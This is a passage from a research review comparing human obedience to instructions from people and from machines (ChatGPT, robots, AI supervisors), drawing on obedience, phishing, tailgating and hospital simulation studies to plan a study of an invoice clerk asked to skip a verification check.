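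Suri and colleagues preregistered the prediction that more people would follow a rule from a person than one from ChatGPT. But 313 people followed the rule in each group, or 64.3% of the 487 who had a rule from ChatGPT and 63.9% of the 490 who had one from a person.

They also ran an equivalence test that treated gaps of up to 6.7 points as negligible. This bound is the upper end of their estimate, from an earlier experiment, of how much demand characteristics shift compliance in this task. The 90% interval for the gap between ChatGPT and the person runs from about −5 to +5 points, so the two count as equivalent. With a bound of 5 points, the test would have narrowly failed to show equivalence. The test does not show whether a gap of five or six points would matter to an accounts office.

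Nearly two-thirds of participants gave up money to follow a pointless rule. To explain this, Suri and colleagues use a theory with four possible motives for following rules: respect for rules as such, rewards and penalties, other people's expectations, and concern for others. The task rules out concern for others, and its reward favours breaking the rule, so they measured the two remaining motives, respect for rules and other people's expectations.

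After the coins task, participants said what people should do in such situations and guessed how many others had followed the rule. They also rated how appropriate it was to follow or break it, and guessed how most others would rate this. Accurate guesses could earn them money. The answers hardly differed between the groups. For example, the average guess was that 68% had followed the rule when it came from ChatGPT and 67% when it came from the person.

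Participants then said whether they would follow the rule if a given share of the others disapproved of breaking it. These answers could also affect their pay. When almost nobody disapproved, 44% of each group said they would follow it. When almost everybody disapproved, 74% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80% the person's, a difference that could be due to chance. A little over a third of each group said they would follow the rule whatever the others thought. So people seem to have responded much more to the rule and to what the others thought than to who had chosen the rule.

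Participants showed how close they felt to the rule setter by adjusting the overlap between two circles on the screen, one for themselves and one for ChatGPT or another Prolific user. On a scale from 1 to 11, closeness averaged 5.7 for the Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT. It didn't clearly predict what participants did with the coins. Among people with a rule from ChatGPT, 67% of those who felt closer to it complied, compared with 62% of the rest. The gap for the human rule setter was similar, and neither gap was significant. Closeness did predict participants' answers about what they would do if others disapproved, by about 2 points for each step on the closeness scale.

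This could hide a small disadvantage for the machine. Participants felt nearly two steps less close to ChatGPT, which at 2 points a step would lower their willingness to follow it by 3 or 4 points. In those hypothetical answers, they were about 3 points less willing to follow ChatGPT, but that difference is small enough to be chance and disappears once the analysis accounts for closeness. Participants reported closeness after their decisions, so some may have felt close to the rule setter because they had followed the rule.

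The experiment is strong evidence about arbitrary rules but weaker evidence about requests to skip verification. Its rule required people to wait, which cost them money, whereas agreeing to skip a check would save the clerk a minute. Participants also had nothing to verify, because neither ChatGPT nor the Prolific user had claimed that anything was correct. The experiment therefore measures compliance and hardly any deference.

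The human rule setter was an anonymous peer with no rank, who would never learn what the participant did. A message from Maria in purchasing differs in both respects. Participants also read the rule in the researchers' instructions and may have been obeying the researchers in both groups. In an earlier coins task, 58% followed a rule set by the experimenter, so a rule may work about equally well whoever is named as its source.

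### Robots as experimenters and coaches

People usually obey a robot's instructions less than a person's. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Placing robots in positions of authority* with the dull job of renaming computer files. The experimenter, either a person in a lab coat or a small, childlike humanoid robot called Nao, urged participants to continue when they wanted to stop. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% obeyed the person and 46% obeyed the robot. The University of Manitoba's news site, UM Today, reports that those 46% kept renaming files for 80 minutes after saying they wanted to quit.

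The two experimenters differed in more than whether they were human. A lab coat suggests rank, while Nao looks and sounds harmless. Some participants may also have taken the robot's odd commands for a malfunction, or treated a person behind it as the real authority. A request from Maria to skip a check looks like pressure, but a clerk might take the same request from the Invoice Assistant for a bug, or for the wish of whoever installed the software.

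The robot's looks don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, tested robots of different shapes and found no effect of shape on obedience. About half of the participants kept following a robot's instructions after saying they wanted to stop. Their obedience seemed to depend more on how much authority they thought the robot had.

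More recent work at SWPS University in Poland found a much smaller gap, with 63% of participants obeying a humanoid robot and 75% obeying a person. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, which a count of who obeyed would not show.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people obeyed. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach called Alex who told them how many they had found. Participants could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, Alex urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Milgram's prods. The fifth request ended the session, and there was no test.

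In the first experiment, 60 civilians each had one coach, either a person, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). After first asking to move on, they kept practising for an average of 21.5 minutes with the person and just under 10 with either robot. The second experiment used 91 US Air Force cadets and added Baxter, a robot about six feet tall. The cadets continued for an average of 27.6 minutes with the person and 8 to 11 with the robots. Baxter's size didn't increase obedience, and military training didn't make the cadets noticeably more obedient to machines.

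These gaps are far too large to be chance, but each experiment had only one human coach. The first used one of the researchers, and the second used a fourth-year cadet to coach mostly first-year participants. Part of the gap may therefore be due to those two women, or to the cadet's seniority, rather than to human coaches in general.

The first experiment also left out seven participants who hadn't finished within the hour. The people who obey longest are the most likely to run out of time. If most of those seven had the human coach, the true gap was larger than the reported one.

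Some participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them. Haring and colleagues suggest that this made the robots seem less expert, so participants deferred to them less, while ordinary social norms kept participants complying with the human coach. Participants had some reason to doubt any coach, because the screen kept showing scores just above the pass mark, which they didn't know were invented.

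People obeyed a robot as often as they obeyed a person in an experiment based on Milgram's task. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had either a professor or a robot tell people to give shocks to someone in the next room. Each group had 20 people, and the news service Science in Poland reports that two in each withdrew. The procedure stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, for ethical reasons.

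The identical 90% rates are not strong evidence that the robot had as much authority as the professor. With 20 people per group, the true rates could differ by about 20 points in either direction. There was also little room for a difference, because almost everyone completes the short procedure. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 36 of 40 people in the usual role completed it under a human professor.

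### Orders from an AI supervisor to treat someone unfairly

In an online experiment on instructions that harm a colleague, 491 people played a personnel officer who had to cut a single parent's pay by up to $5,000. After they proposed a figure, their supervisor told them to cut $4,151, on the grounds that single parents miss more work. They could then revise their figure. The supervisor was either a senior human colleague or a computer program, with the same place on the organisation chart and the same power over the participant's promotion and pay.

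On average, participants moved 31% of the way from their own figure to the person's and 24% of the way to the program's. The difference is modest, but participants also obeyed the person more in three further experiments on the same question, including one with real money at stake. They thought the program was less able to think and feel, which may be why they followed it less. People who said they generally obey their bosses without objecting favoured the human supervisor most, so their habit of obedience doesn't seem to carry over fully to a machine supervisor.

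*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people also followed an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommended behaving ethically. This doesn't fit the idea that people might discount the program because they don't trust software with a moral decision, since they should then be at least as willing to take good advice from it as bad. The paper attributes the difference to evaluation apprehension, which is worry about how others will judge you. People worried less about an AI supervisor's judgment, and they followed its recommendations more when it seemed more human.

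A clerk could likewise believe the Invoice Assistant more than Maria and still obey Maria more often, because only Maria can think her difficult.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments used very different people for the comparison with a machine.

| Experiment | Role of the person | Obeyed the person | Obeyed the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suri and colleagues | Another online worker | 64% | 64% |
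| Cormier and colleagues | Experimenter in a lab coat | 86% | 46% |
| SWPS University | Authority figure | 75% | 63% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Professor | 90% | 90% |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Senior cadet as coach | 28 minutes | 8 to 11 minutes |

Small samples explain only part of the disagreement. They make the result from Grzyb and colleagues hard to interpret, since it is compatible with the 12-point gap at SWPS University. But the coins task showed no gap with nearly 500 people per group, while the radar task showed gaps that chance can't explain, so those two results must differ because the situations were different.

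Harm to others doesn't explain why the results differ either. People obeyed the person more than the machine when the task was boring, as in renaming files, and when the order was unfair to a single parent. The shock experiment involved the most serious apparent harm and found no difference.

Rank fits the results better. In the coins task, neither the person nor the machine setting the rule had any rank, while the people giving instructions in the other experiments had a lab coat, a title or a coaching job. But in the radar and pay-cut experiments, the machines had the same jobs as the people, and participants still obeyed the machines less. Rank may therefore increase obedience to a person more than obedience to a machine.

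Other evidence on robots in positions of authority is mixed. University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes research in which acting like an authority made a robot less persuasive. One explanation it offers is that people find it hard to see a robot as a legitimate authority. But McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, cites an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which participants worked with a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority. If that result holds generally, the label "Invoice Assistant, approved by Finance" could matter more than whether the sender is software.

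Physical presence has some effect, but it can't explain why people obey a person more than a robot in the same room. In the first radar experiment, half of the coaches were in the room and half appeared on live video. Participants kept practising for about 16 minutes with a coach in the room and 12 with one on a screen, a borderline significant difference. The human coach's advantage over the robots was much larger.

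A person's presence may matter mainly because people then have to refuse face to face. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* cites an analysis of the different versions of Milgram's experiment. An average of 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% in versions where they couldn't.

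Fear of confrontation, or of being judged, explains more of these results than rank or presence alone. In the coins study, participants had nobody to disappoint, and the name made no difference. In the radar study, participants had to press a button against the wishes of a coach who was watching, and they waited much longer to do so when the coach was a person. In the pay-cut study, participants only imagined a supervisor, and the difference between person and machine was small.

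In one experiment that doesn't fit the other results, an instructor asked participants to do up to 18 embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% completed all of them, whether the instructor was a virtual character or a person on video chat. Having a person watch should have made refusing harder, but performing for a person may also have been more embarrassing, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

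How much people give up by obeying and how many requests they get may matter too. In the first radar experiment, all 20 people with a human coach and 38 of the 40 with a robot gave in at least once. The large difference was in how long they continued over as many as four requests. In the coins task, people made one quick decision that involved a modest sacrifice, and the source of the instruction made no measurable difference. The clerk also gets one request, and complying saves her effort. Researchers studying her should therefore expect a gap much closer to the one in the coins task than to the one in the radar task, and plan for groups large enough to detect it.

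## Field trials and workplace simulations with scripted requests

In a field trial, people receive a scripted request to bypass a real safeguard, such as a locked door or a maximum dose, while they are going home, reading their email or working a night shift. Unlike people in a laboratory, they don't know they are being studied, so they have no experimenter to please. But researchers usually can't ask for consent beforehand and often learn little about people's reasons. Hospital simulations fall in between, since participants know that the patient is a dummy but may not know that the senior doctor's mistake is deliberate.

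### A robot at a locked door

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested whether people would let a robot into a secured building. On evenings in March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot at the entrances of two student residences at Harvard University. The doors opened only with a card, and signs told residents not to let others follow them in. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. The robot asked whoever came along to let it in, and could enter only if someone held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair users. A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies from a short list.

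In other trials the robot was inside and asked to get out, or it carried cookies and the name of an invented food-delivery company.

| Robot and request | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

Letting the robot out is a useful baseline because it is the same favour without the risk of admitting a stranger. Booth and colleagues expected people to be more likely to let it out than in. The rates were 40% for letting it out and 19% for letting it in, but the difference wasn't significant, and they conclude that people were equally likely to help in either direction. A sample of 26 people is too small to establish that. The data are consistent with anything from people being 57 percentage points more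 likely to let the robot out to 15 points more likely to let it in.

Many of the people who met the plain robot said they didn't know what it was for, and some saw no harm in leaving it outside. So refusing to let it in isn't good evidence that someone was guarding the door. Nearly everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies, which explained why it was there but didn't show that it was allowed in. Refusals are largely free of this ambiguity in the study with the clerk, because she has to deal with invoice 14.

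Only one of the 108 people in Booth and colleagues' study asked whether the robot had card access. The robot had no answer and repeated its request, and the group let it in anyway. Another person ran to fetch the security guard, which was a sensible check, but the guard knew about the study and let them both in. The researchers counted that trial as a refusal.

Groups admitted the plain robot 71% of the time, compared with 19% for people on their own. Some of the difference is expected, because only one member of a group has to hold the door. If each member had a 19% chance of helping and decided independently, about 39% of groups of the sizes in the study would have let the robot in. Booth and colleagues suggest that company reassured people or led them to suppress their doubts. That may be right, but the 19% comes from 16 people, and the true figure could be as high as 46%, which would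 explain the whole difference.

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and the robot still got help in 13 of them. It got help in about half of the other trials. The interviews may have produced some of this difference. According to one description in the paper, the researchers asked people who had helped about their concerns, which is more likely to bring up bombs than asking people who had refused why they did so. People also declined the interview in 18 trials, and any fear they hadn't mentioned was counted as no fear. The trials are good evidence that some people thought of a bomb and held the door anyway, but they don't provide good evidence that this fear makes people more helpful.

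Some of the help had little to do with trust. One participant said she had let the robot in only to share the video. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38), but they rated their trust after the encounter.

Booth and colleagues didn't have a human visitor make the same request, so their study doesn't show whether people admit a robot more readily than a person. They cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, but that was in 1999 and in a very different kind of building.

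### Passwords for a friend and for a stranger

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) compared requests for credentials from two kinds of human sender. In April 2005, the researchers emailed Indiana University students a link to a website that asked for their university password but was visibly not the university's. For 487 students, the email seemed to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from social network sites. For 94 others, it seemed to come from a stranger with a university address.

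Of the students who heard from a "friend", 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who heard from a stranger. With this many people, a gap of 56 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers checked the passwords against the university's login system without storing them.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The students could check the request by looking at the site's address, and the password count suggests that a friend's name made them less likely to do so or less likely to care. But people also open email from friends more readily, and the two success rates include everyone who was sent a message, whether or not they read it. If only half of the students read the stranger's email, about a third of those readers gave up their password. So the 56-point gap may reflect both trust in a friend and the habit of ignoring strangers. The clerk's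 study separates these better because the message appears on the screen where she is working.

In a third version, a coding error sent each of 260 students a message that was addressed to someone else and supposedly written by the student. Even so, 139 of them (53%) entered their password. A pilot with a few people would probably have caught the error.

The published counts for the three versions cover 841 of the 921 students who received a message. The other 80 hardly matter for the main result. Even if all of them had been in the friend group and had withheld their passwords, 62% of that group would still have given theirs up, nearly four times the rate in the stranger group.

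Rank may have an effect similar to friendship. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at West Point in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link from a fictitious colonel. But the test counted clicks rather than passwords. The link also concerned the cadets' grades, so many may have clicked to see how they had done.

These results don't apply directly to the colleague who asks the clerk to approve his sign-in. The students could have recognised the false site from its address, whereas a sign-in prompt comes from the genuine system no matter who triggered it. The students were also 18 to 24 years old, had published their friendships online, and took part more than twenty years ago. A new study would be needed to measure the effect of a friend's name on office workers today.

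### Nurses who received an order by telephone

Charles Hofling's hospital experiment, published in 1966, comes closest to the clerk's situation. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher posing as a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He ordered a drug that wasn't on the ward's approved list, at twice the maximum dose stated on its label. Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephone order. The nurses had to act before the doctor had signed anything, so this was a skip request in the full sense.

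Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, actually a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. In interviews afterward, about half said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Only the second group deferred to the doctor about the dose. The others had the label in front of them but missed what it meant, much like the engineering students who opened every reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis. The count of 21 doesn't distinguish between the two groups, and the interviews may not do so reliably, because it may be easier to say "I didn't notice" than "I noticed and went ahead."

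Many of the nurses were also used to breaking the rule about telephone orders. They said doctors often phoned in orders and became annoyed when refused. Hofling had no comparison group that received the same order from someone without a doctor's authority, or a safe order by telephone, so nobody can say how much of the 95% was due to the caller's rank and how much to routine.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with 18 nurses and got nearly the opposite result. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could consult their colleagues. Only two of the 18 got ready to give the overdose.

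Samples this small give only rough rates. Hofling's 95% is compatible with a true rate as low as 77%, and Rank and Jacobson's 11% with one as high as 35%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the experiments, although the hospitals and the decade also changed.

The change of drug probably explains a good deal of the difference. A nurse who gives Valium regularly knows roughly what a normal dose is, so she can check the order from memory and recognise an overdose immediately. That should help nurses like the half of Hofling's who hadn't noticed the dose. It should also help nurses like the other half, because it is harder to believe that a doctor knows best about a drug whose dangers they have learned.

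A colleague can offer both a second opinion and support in refusing. A nurse who suspects the dose is wrong but doesn't want to contradict a doctor may find it easier to refuse once someone else has said, "That can't be right." JoVE attributes the drop in compliance to the chance to talk to others. But Rank and Jacobson changed the drug, the caller and the access to colleagues all at once, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require experiments that change one factor at a time, with far more than 18 nurses.

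The caller's familiar name is the least likely explanation for the drop in compliance. In the phishing experiment, a known name made people much more willing to comply, and a known doctor should also be easier to trust than an unknown one. Unless the nurses knew this doctor well enough to find the order out of character, the name probably raised compliance, and the drug and the colleagues had to lower it by more.

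Being with other people seems to have had opposite effects in the two settings. At the Harvard dormitory, groups were more likely than single people to admit the robot, whereas at the hospital, nurses with access to colleagues mostly refused the request. The companions' knowledge may explain the difference. Another nurse knows what Valium does and works under the same rules, but a friend at the door knew no more about the robot than anyone else, and many groups mainly found it something to laugh about. This suggests that in an accounts office, asking a colleague helps if the colleague can see the purchase order or knows the supplier, but otherwise may do little good or even some harm.

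### Simulated emergencies with a senior doctor who is wrong

More recent studies use simulated patients, which removes the danger and lets researchers film everything. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, had an actor playing a senior physician walk in on 48 teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. He ordered a drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong route, and half of the teams followed the order. With 48 teams, the true rate could be from about 35% to 65%.

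Raters scored the videos for how well each team challenged the order and how domineering the actor was. Teams that challenged poorly were more likely to follow the order, which is expected because a successful challenge means the order isn't followed. More informatively, teams also followed the order more often when the actor's manner was more hierarchical, so he evidently didn't behave the same way every time. This is only a correlation, however. The actor may have become more domineering because a team was already giving way, and differences between the hospitals may also have contributed.

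*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) studied individuals rather than teams. Each of 59 students assisted a senior doctor, again an actor, who kept failing to insert a breathing tube while the dummy patient's oxygen level fell. The students were training as respiratory therapists or advanced paramedics, and had practised speaking up for a patient in class about two weeks before the study began. Thirty-eight of them (64%) challenged the doctor directly, for example by insisting that he stop.

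The other 21 students asked a question or made a suggestion four times on average, and read out the oxygen level five times. Violato and colleagues didn't count any of this as a challenge, because they wanted one that the doctor couldn't easily brush aside. Under a looser scoring rule, most of these students would have counted as speaking up. According to the observers, every student realised that the patient was in danger. If so, these 21 went along with the doctor while disagreeing with him, so the study measured compliance rather than deference to his judgement.

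Even the strict rule required some judgment. The two raters initially agreed on 51 of the 59 students (kappa 0.67) and settled the rest by discussion. Sessions had a two-minute limit, but the instructor could extend it for a student who seemed about to challenge, which may have raised the 64% slightly.

The actor also told students that he was responsible for the outcome. All 21 students who never challenged him heard this, whereas ten of the 38 who did had challenged him before he could say it. This difference doesn't show that the statement silenced people, because anyone who never challenged him would nearly always have stayed in the scenario long enough to hear it. Violato and colleagues do describe students backing away after hearing the statement, which fits the idea that it silenced them, but to measure its effect, the researchers would have had to choose at random who heard it. According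 to JoVE, Krackow and Blass found in 1995 that nurses who defied doctors' orders felt more personally responsible than those who obeyed, though this too is only a correlation.

For half of the students, another actor played a distressed relative. Violato and colleagues expected her to distract the students and make them less likely to challenge the doctor. But among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged him when the relative was there, compared with 6 of 20 when she wasn't. The relative questioned the doctor and showed concern for the patient, so perhaps the students felt less alone in objecting. Most of the paramedic students challenged him whether or not she was there.

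People evidently sometimes follow an order even when they know it is wrong. In a simulation reported in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), most trainee anaesthetists obeyed a supervisor's order to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most didn't question the order even when the team was less hierarchical.

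Training can help if it covers how to challenge someone. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general teamwork training. Violato and colleagues had half of their students write about the harm that obedience can do to patients, but this made no detectable difference a week later. The spacecraft experiments had a similar result, in that practice helped when it matched the failure. The clerk may need to practise telling a colleague no as well as spotting a wrong account number.

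### What realism costs

The closer a study comes to ordinary life, the less its participants can agree to in advance.

| Study | What participants knew beforehand | Consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booth and colleagues | Nothing | Asked afterwards, with the choice to stay out of the study |
| Jagatic and colleagues | Nothing | The ethics committee waived it, and an email explained the study afterwards |
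| Hofling | Nothing | None, but an interview followed within about half an hour |
| Violato and colleagues | That it was a simulation, but not its real purpose | Asked beforehand and again once they knew the purpose |

Asking for consent afterwards gives people control over their data, but it can't undo the encounter. Booth and colleagues had to run after students who had avoided the door because of the robot. The procedure can also distort the results, because people who feel foolish about having helped have the most reason to withdraw. News of the robot also spread, so the researchers excluded about ten people who had already heard of the study and moved between the two buildings to find people who hadn't.

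The phishing experiment used 810 people as apparent senders without asking them. When friends told them about the emails, some thought their computers had a virus, and some may have changed their passwords needlessly in the last weeks of the semester. Of the 1,731 people involved, 30 complained to the support centre and seven asked to be excluded. Jagatic and colleagues regard this as relatively few, but embarrassed people may not complain. Nobody admitted on the project's blog to falling for the email, though some participants there wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. CNetS's *Social Phishing*, the research group's page about the study, adds that early reports set off a local debate.

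Hofling's nurses were probably worse off than participants who are given a false invoice in a made-up office. JoVE reports that the nurses felt embarrassed, guilty and mildly anxious afterwards. They had also learned something unpleasant about themselves at their own workplace, from people they hadn't agreed to meet.

Simulations avoid most of this harm, but participants may guess their purpose. Violato and colleagues included famous obedience researchers in a list of names and asked students which ones they recognised. They kept the data from two students who recognised Milgram's name, but removed a third student who had a psychology degree and had guessed the purpose. The students also knew that no patient could die, which could make them more willing to challenge the doctor or less concerned about the dummy. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the 64% isn't a reliable estimate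 of the share who would challenge a real doctor.

None of these trials sent the same request under both a machine's name and a person's. They show that familiar senders and senior ones can get people to skip a real safeguard, but not whether the Invoice Assistant would do better or worse than Maria. An employer could test this with less deception by asking staff at the start of the year whether they would accept a few unannounced test requests, with no effect on their jobs. Those who agreed would be more alert than usual for a while, and perhaps more careful people to begin with, so the measured rate of skipping would be too low. But if the employer chose the sender's name at random, comparing Maria with the software would still be fair among those who agreed, provided neither name made them more suspicious.

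## What people say they would do and what they do

Asking people how they would respond to Maria's message is much easier than sending it to them. Researchers can describe invoice 14 in writing and collect a few hundred answers in an afternoon, without deceiving anyone. But the answers are only predictions, and in obedience research people's predictions of what they would do have been badly wrong.

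Researchers use two formats to ask people what they would do. In a prediction study, participants read about a situation and say what they or other people would do. Researchers sort the answers into categories such as complying, refusing and reporting, and can then compare the share in each category with what people actually did. In a scenario study, participants choose between listed reactions, often many times, while researchers change one detail at a time. Researchers score each choice and compare the averages to see which details affect the choices.

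A prediction question for the clerk could be "Maria asks you to submit this invoice without the comparison. What would you do?" A scenario question might add that Maria is right on 90% of invoices, and offer a choice between "Submit" and "Open the order".

### A flight computer against the gauges

Skitka used scenarios to find out why students in her flight simulator had followed so many wrong directives. Seventy students imagined hearing a loud bang while flying an airliner. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students had to decide which engine to shut down, and they made this choice 18 times. The stated reliability of each source varied from 50% to 90%, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so an average of zero meant that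 a student had followed each equally often.

Students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices, for an average of 0.01. The average was −0.01 among 69 students who imagined a warning system in a car, and 0.04 among 61 who imagined running a nuclear reactor. In all three versions, students were more likely to follow a source the more reliable it was. That makes sense, because if two sources are right 90% and 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and blame different engines, the more reliable one is correct about 69% of the time.

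The averages near zero don't completely rule out a preference for computers. For the airliner, the data are consistent with people choosing the computer 46% to 55% of the time, but for the reactor the share could be nearly 60%.

Few students in the airliner version were neutral. Their scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33. Skitka concludes that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. A simpler explanation may be that students followed the more reliable source and used their preference only to break ties, since both sources had the same stated reliability in six of the 18 choices. A student who did this would score exactly +0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges.

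The car and reactor versions also tested whether people prefer to act. For half of the students, the computer reported a problem and the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for the other half it was the reverse. Students shut the reactor down in a little over two-thirds of their choices, whether the computer or the gauges indicated the problem. In the car version, they tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one. In the simulator, the automated aid's directives were always to press something, so some students may have followed the wrong ones because they were ready to act, and not because the directives came from a machine.

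### When the scenario has already made the check

Skitka wanted to know whether students in the simulator made errors because they saw the gauges but discounted them in favour of the machine, or because they didn't look at the gauges. She reasoned that if people tend to discount gauges, they should also do so on paper, where both readings are in front of them. They didn't discount the gauges on paper, so she concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to look.

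The argument is reasonable but leaves out a third possibility, that people look at a reading without taking it in, as several of the engineering students in the spacecraft experiments did. Skitka's participants had to answer questions about what the computer and the gauges recommended before making any choices. This ruled out both not looking and looking without taking the reading in, so the scenarios can't show which of the two caused the errors in the simulator. The scenarios also removed the moving target and the ten-second limit, and people may discount a gauge under those conditions that they would trust at a desk. Finally, participants saw 18 versions of the same problem in which little changed except two percentages, which encourages people to compare the percentages.

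A scenario that displays all the evidence can't measure skipped checks. Skitka's airliner scenario includes the sentence "You check your engine gauges," so the participant never has to decide whether to look. A written version of invoice 14 would have the same flaw if it said that the invoice lists 500 chairs, the order lists 50, and Maria would like the payment to go through. Hardly anyone would submit it, but that would only show that people can compare two numbers, which the practice round already tests.

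The researchers could instead leave the order closed in the scenario and ask the participant whether she would open it. This question is at least about the right decision, but she would be predicting her own behaviour.

### Forecasts of obedience

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, asked 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would act in his shock experiment. On average, they expected 1.2 of the 100 to press the last switch, and none expected more than three to do so. In the experiment, 26 of 40 people (65%) pressed it, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

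People with more relevant training predicted no better. Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock, and 4% to reach 300 volts. The students, middle-class adults and behavioural scientists he asked also expected virtually everyone to refuse. The agreement among all these groups made their forecasts look more trustworthy than they were. Researchers who get similar answers from ten managers about the Invoice Assistant could be misled in the same way.

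*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared predictions with behaviour in a less violent situation. At VU University in Amsterdam, a stern experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time cut off from all sight and sound. All six had panicked, and he and his colleague had refused to stop when two of them asked. He wanted to repeat the experiment in Amsterdam, and asked the student to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic and leave out the harmful effects. The student then had several minutes alone in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to a research committee.

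A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and predicted what they and the average student would do.

| Reaction | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What students did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeyed | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The gap is wider than the first row shows. Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had written the message first, but Bocchiaro and colleagues count them only as whistleblowers. With those nine included, 123 of the 149 students (83%) complied.

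People evidently think too well of themselves, since they expected the average student to obey about five times as often as they themselves would. But that explains only about 15 points of the 73-point gap between the share who predicted they would obey and the share who actually obeyed. Most of the error remained when people predicted what others would do, which suggests that they misjudged the situation. The 15-point estimate is rough because people may base their guesses about others on what they expect of themselves.

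Part of the misjudgment may come from the description of the study. Readers told about the forms and the mailbox know that reporting the study is possible, but the students in the room had to notice this for themselves while thinking about what to write. According to the experimenter, most of those who refused did so in the first room and then took little interest in anything around them. Skitka's scenarios may also have told readers some of what participants had to notice for themselves.

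Bocchiaro and colleagues conclude that imagined scenarios produce spurious findings that don't generalise. Elsewhere in the paper they claim only that scenarios may suit familiar situations but not complex and unfamiliar ones. Their data support this narrower claim better, because they tested only one, very unusual situation. Someone who has processed invoices for ten years has probably had messages like Maria's before and may remember what she did. Her forecast could be much more accurate than a student's guess about sensory deprivation. But a question about skipping a required check has an obviously correct answer, so even an experienced clerk may claim to be more careful than she is.

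Comparing two requesters cancels out the error in people's predictions only if they underestimate their compliance with Maria and with the software by the same amount. There's no good reason to expect that. People may pride themselves on resisting software and readily admit to helping a colleague. Predicted compliance is also so low that a difference has little room to appear. If only 4% of people say they would skip the comparison for either requester, the true rates could still be 50% and 30%.

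People are also unreliable judges of what would influence them. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a workplace survey by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which 150 people from many professions expected organisational factors to matter far more in decisions to report wrongdoing than they appeared to, and underrated loyalty and concern for others. So if clerks say that Maria's position in purchasing would sway them, friendship may still influence them more.

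### What predictions are good for

Predictions are still worth collecting, as long as nobody treats them as rates of behaviour. They can cover situations that no ethics committee would allow, such as a burning engine or an overheating reactor. They are also quick to collect. Skitka's 70 students made 1,260 choices about the airliner, whereas the clerk's study takes half an hour of a person's time to get one answer to a skip request.

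People's predictions of what they would do can help researchers write the script. If thirty people read Maria's message and write down how they would reply, they will probably come up with questions and excuses that the researchers hadn't thought of. Each can become a row in the table of response branches. People overestimate how often they would refuse, but that matters little here because the script needs a reply to a refusal however rare refusals are.

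Asking people is the natural way to find out what they think is right. In the coins task, for example, participants said what people should do and guessed what others approved of. The 138 students in Amsterdam also provided useful evidence of this kind. If nearly all of them thought they would refuse or report the study, the students who wrote the message probably didn't do so because their university regarded it as acceptable. Similarly, if all the clerks in an accounts office say they would open the order and half of them don't, another memo about the rule is unlikely to help.

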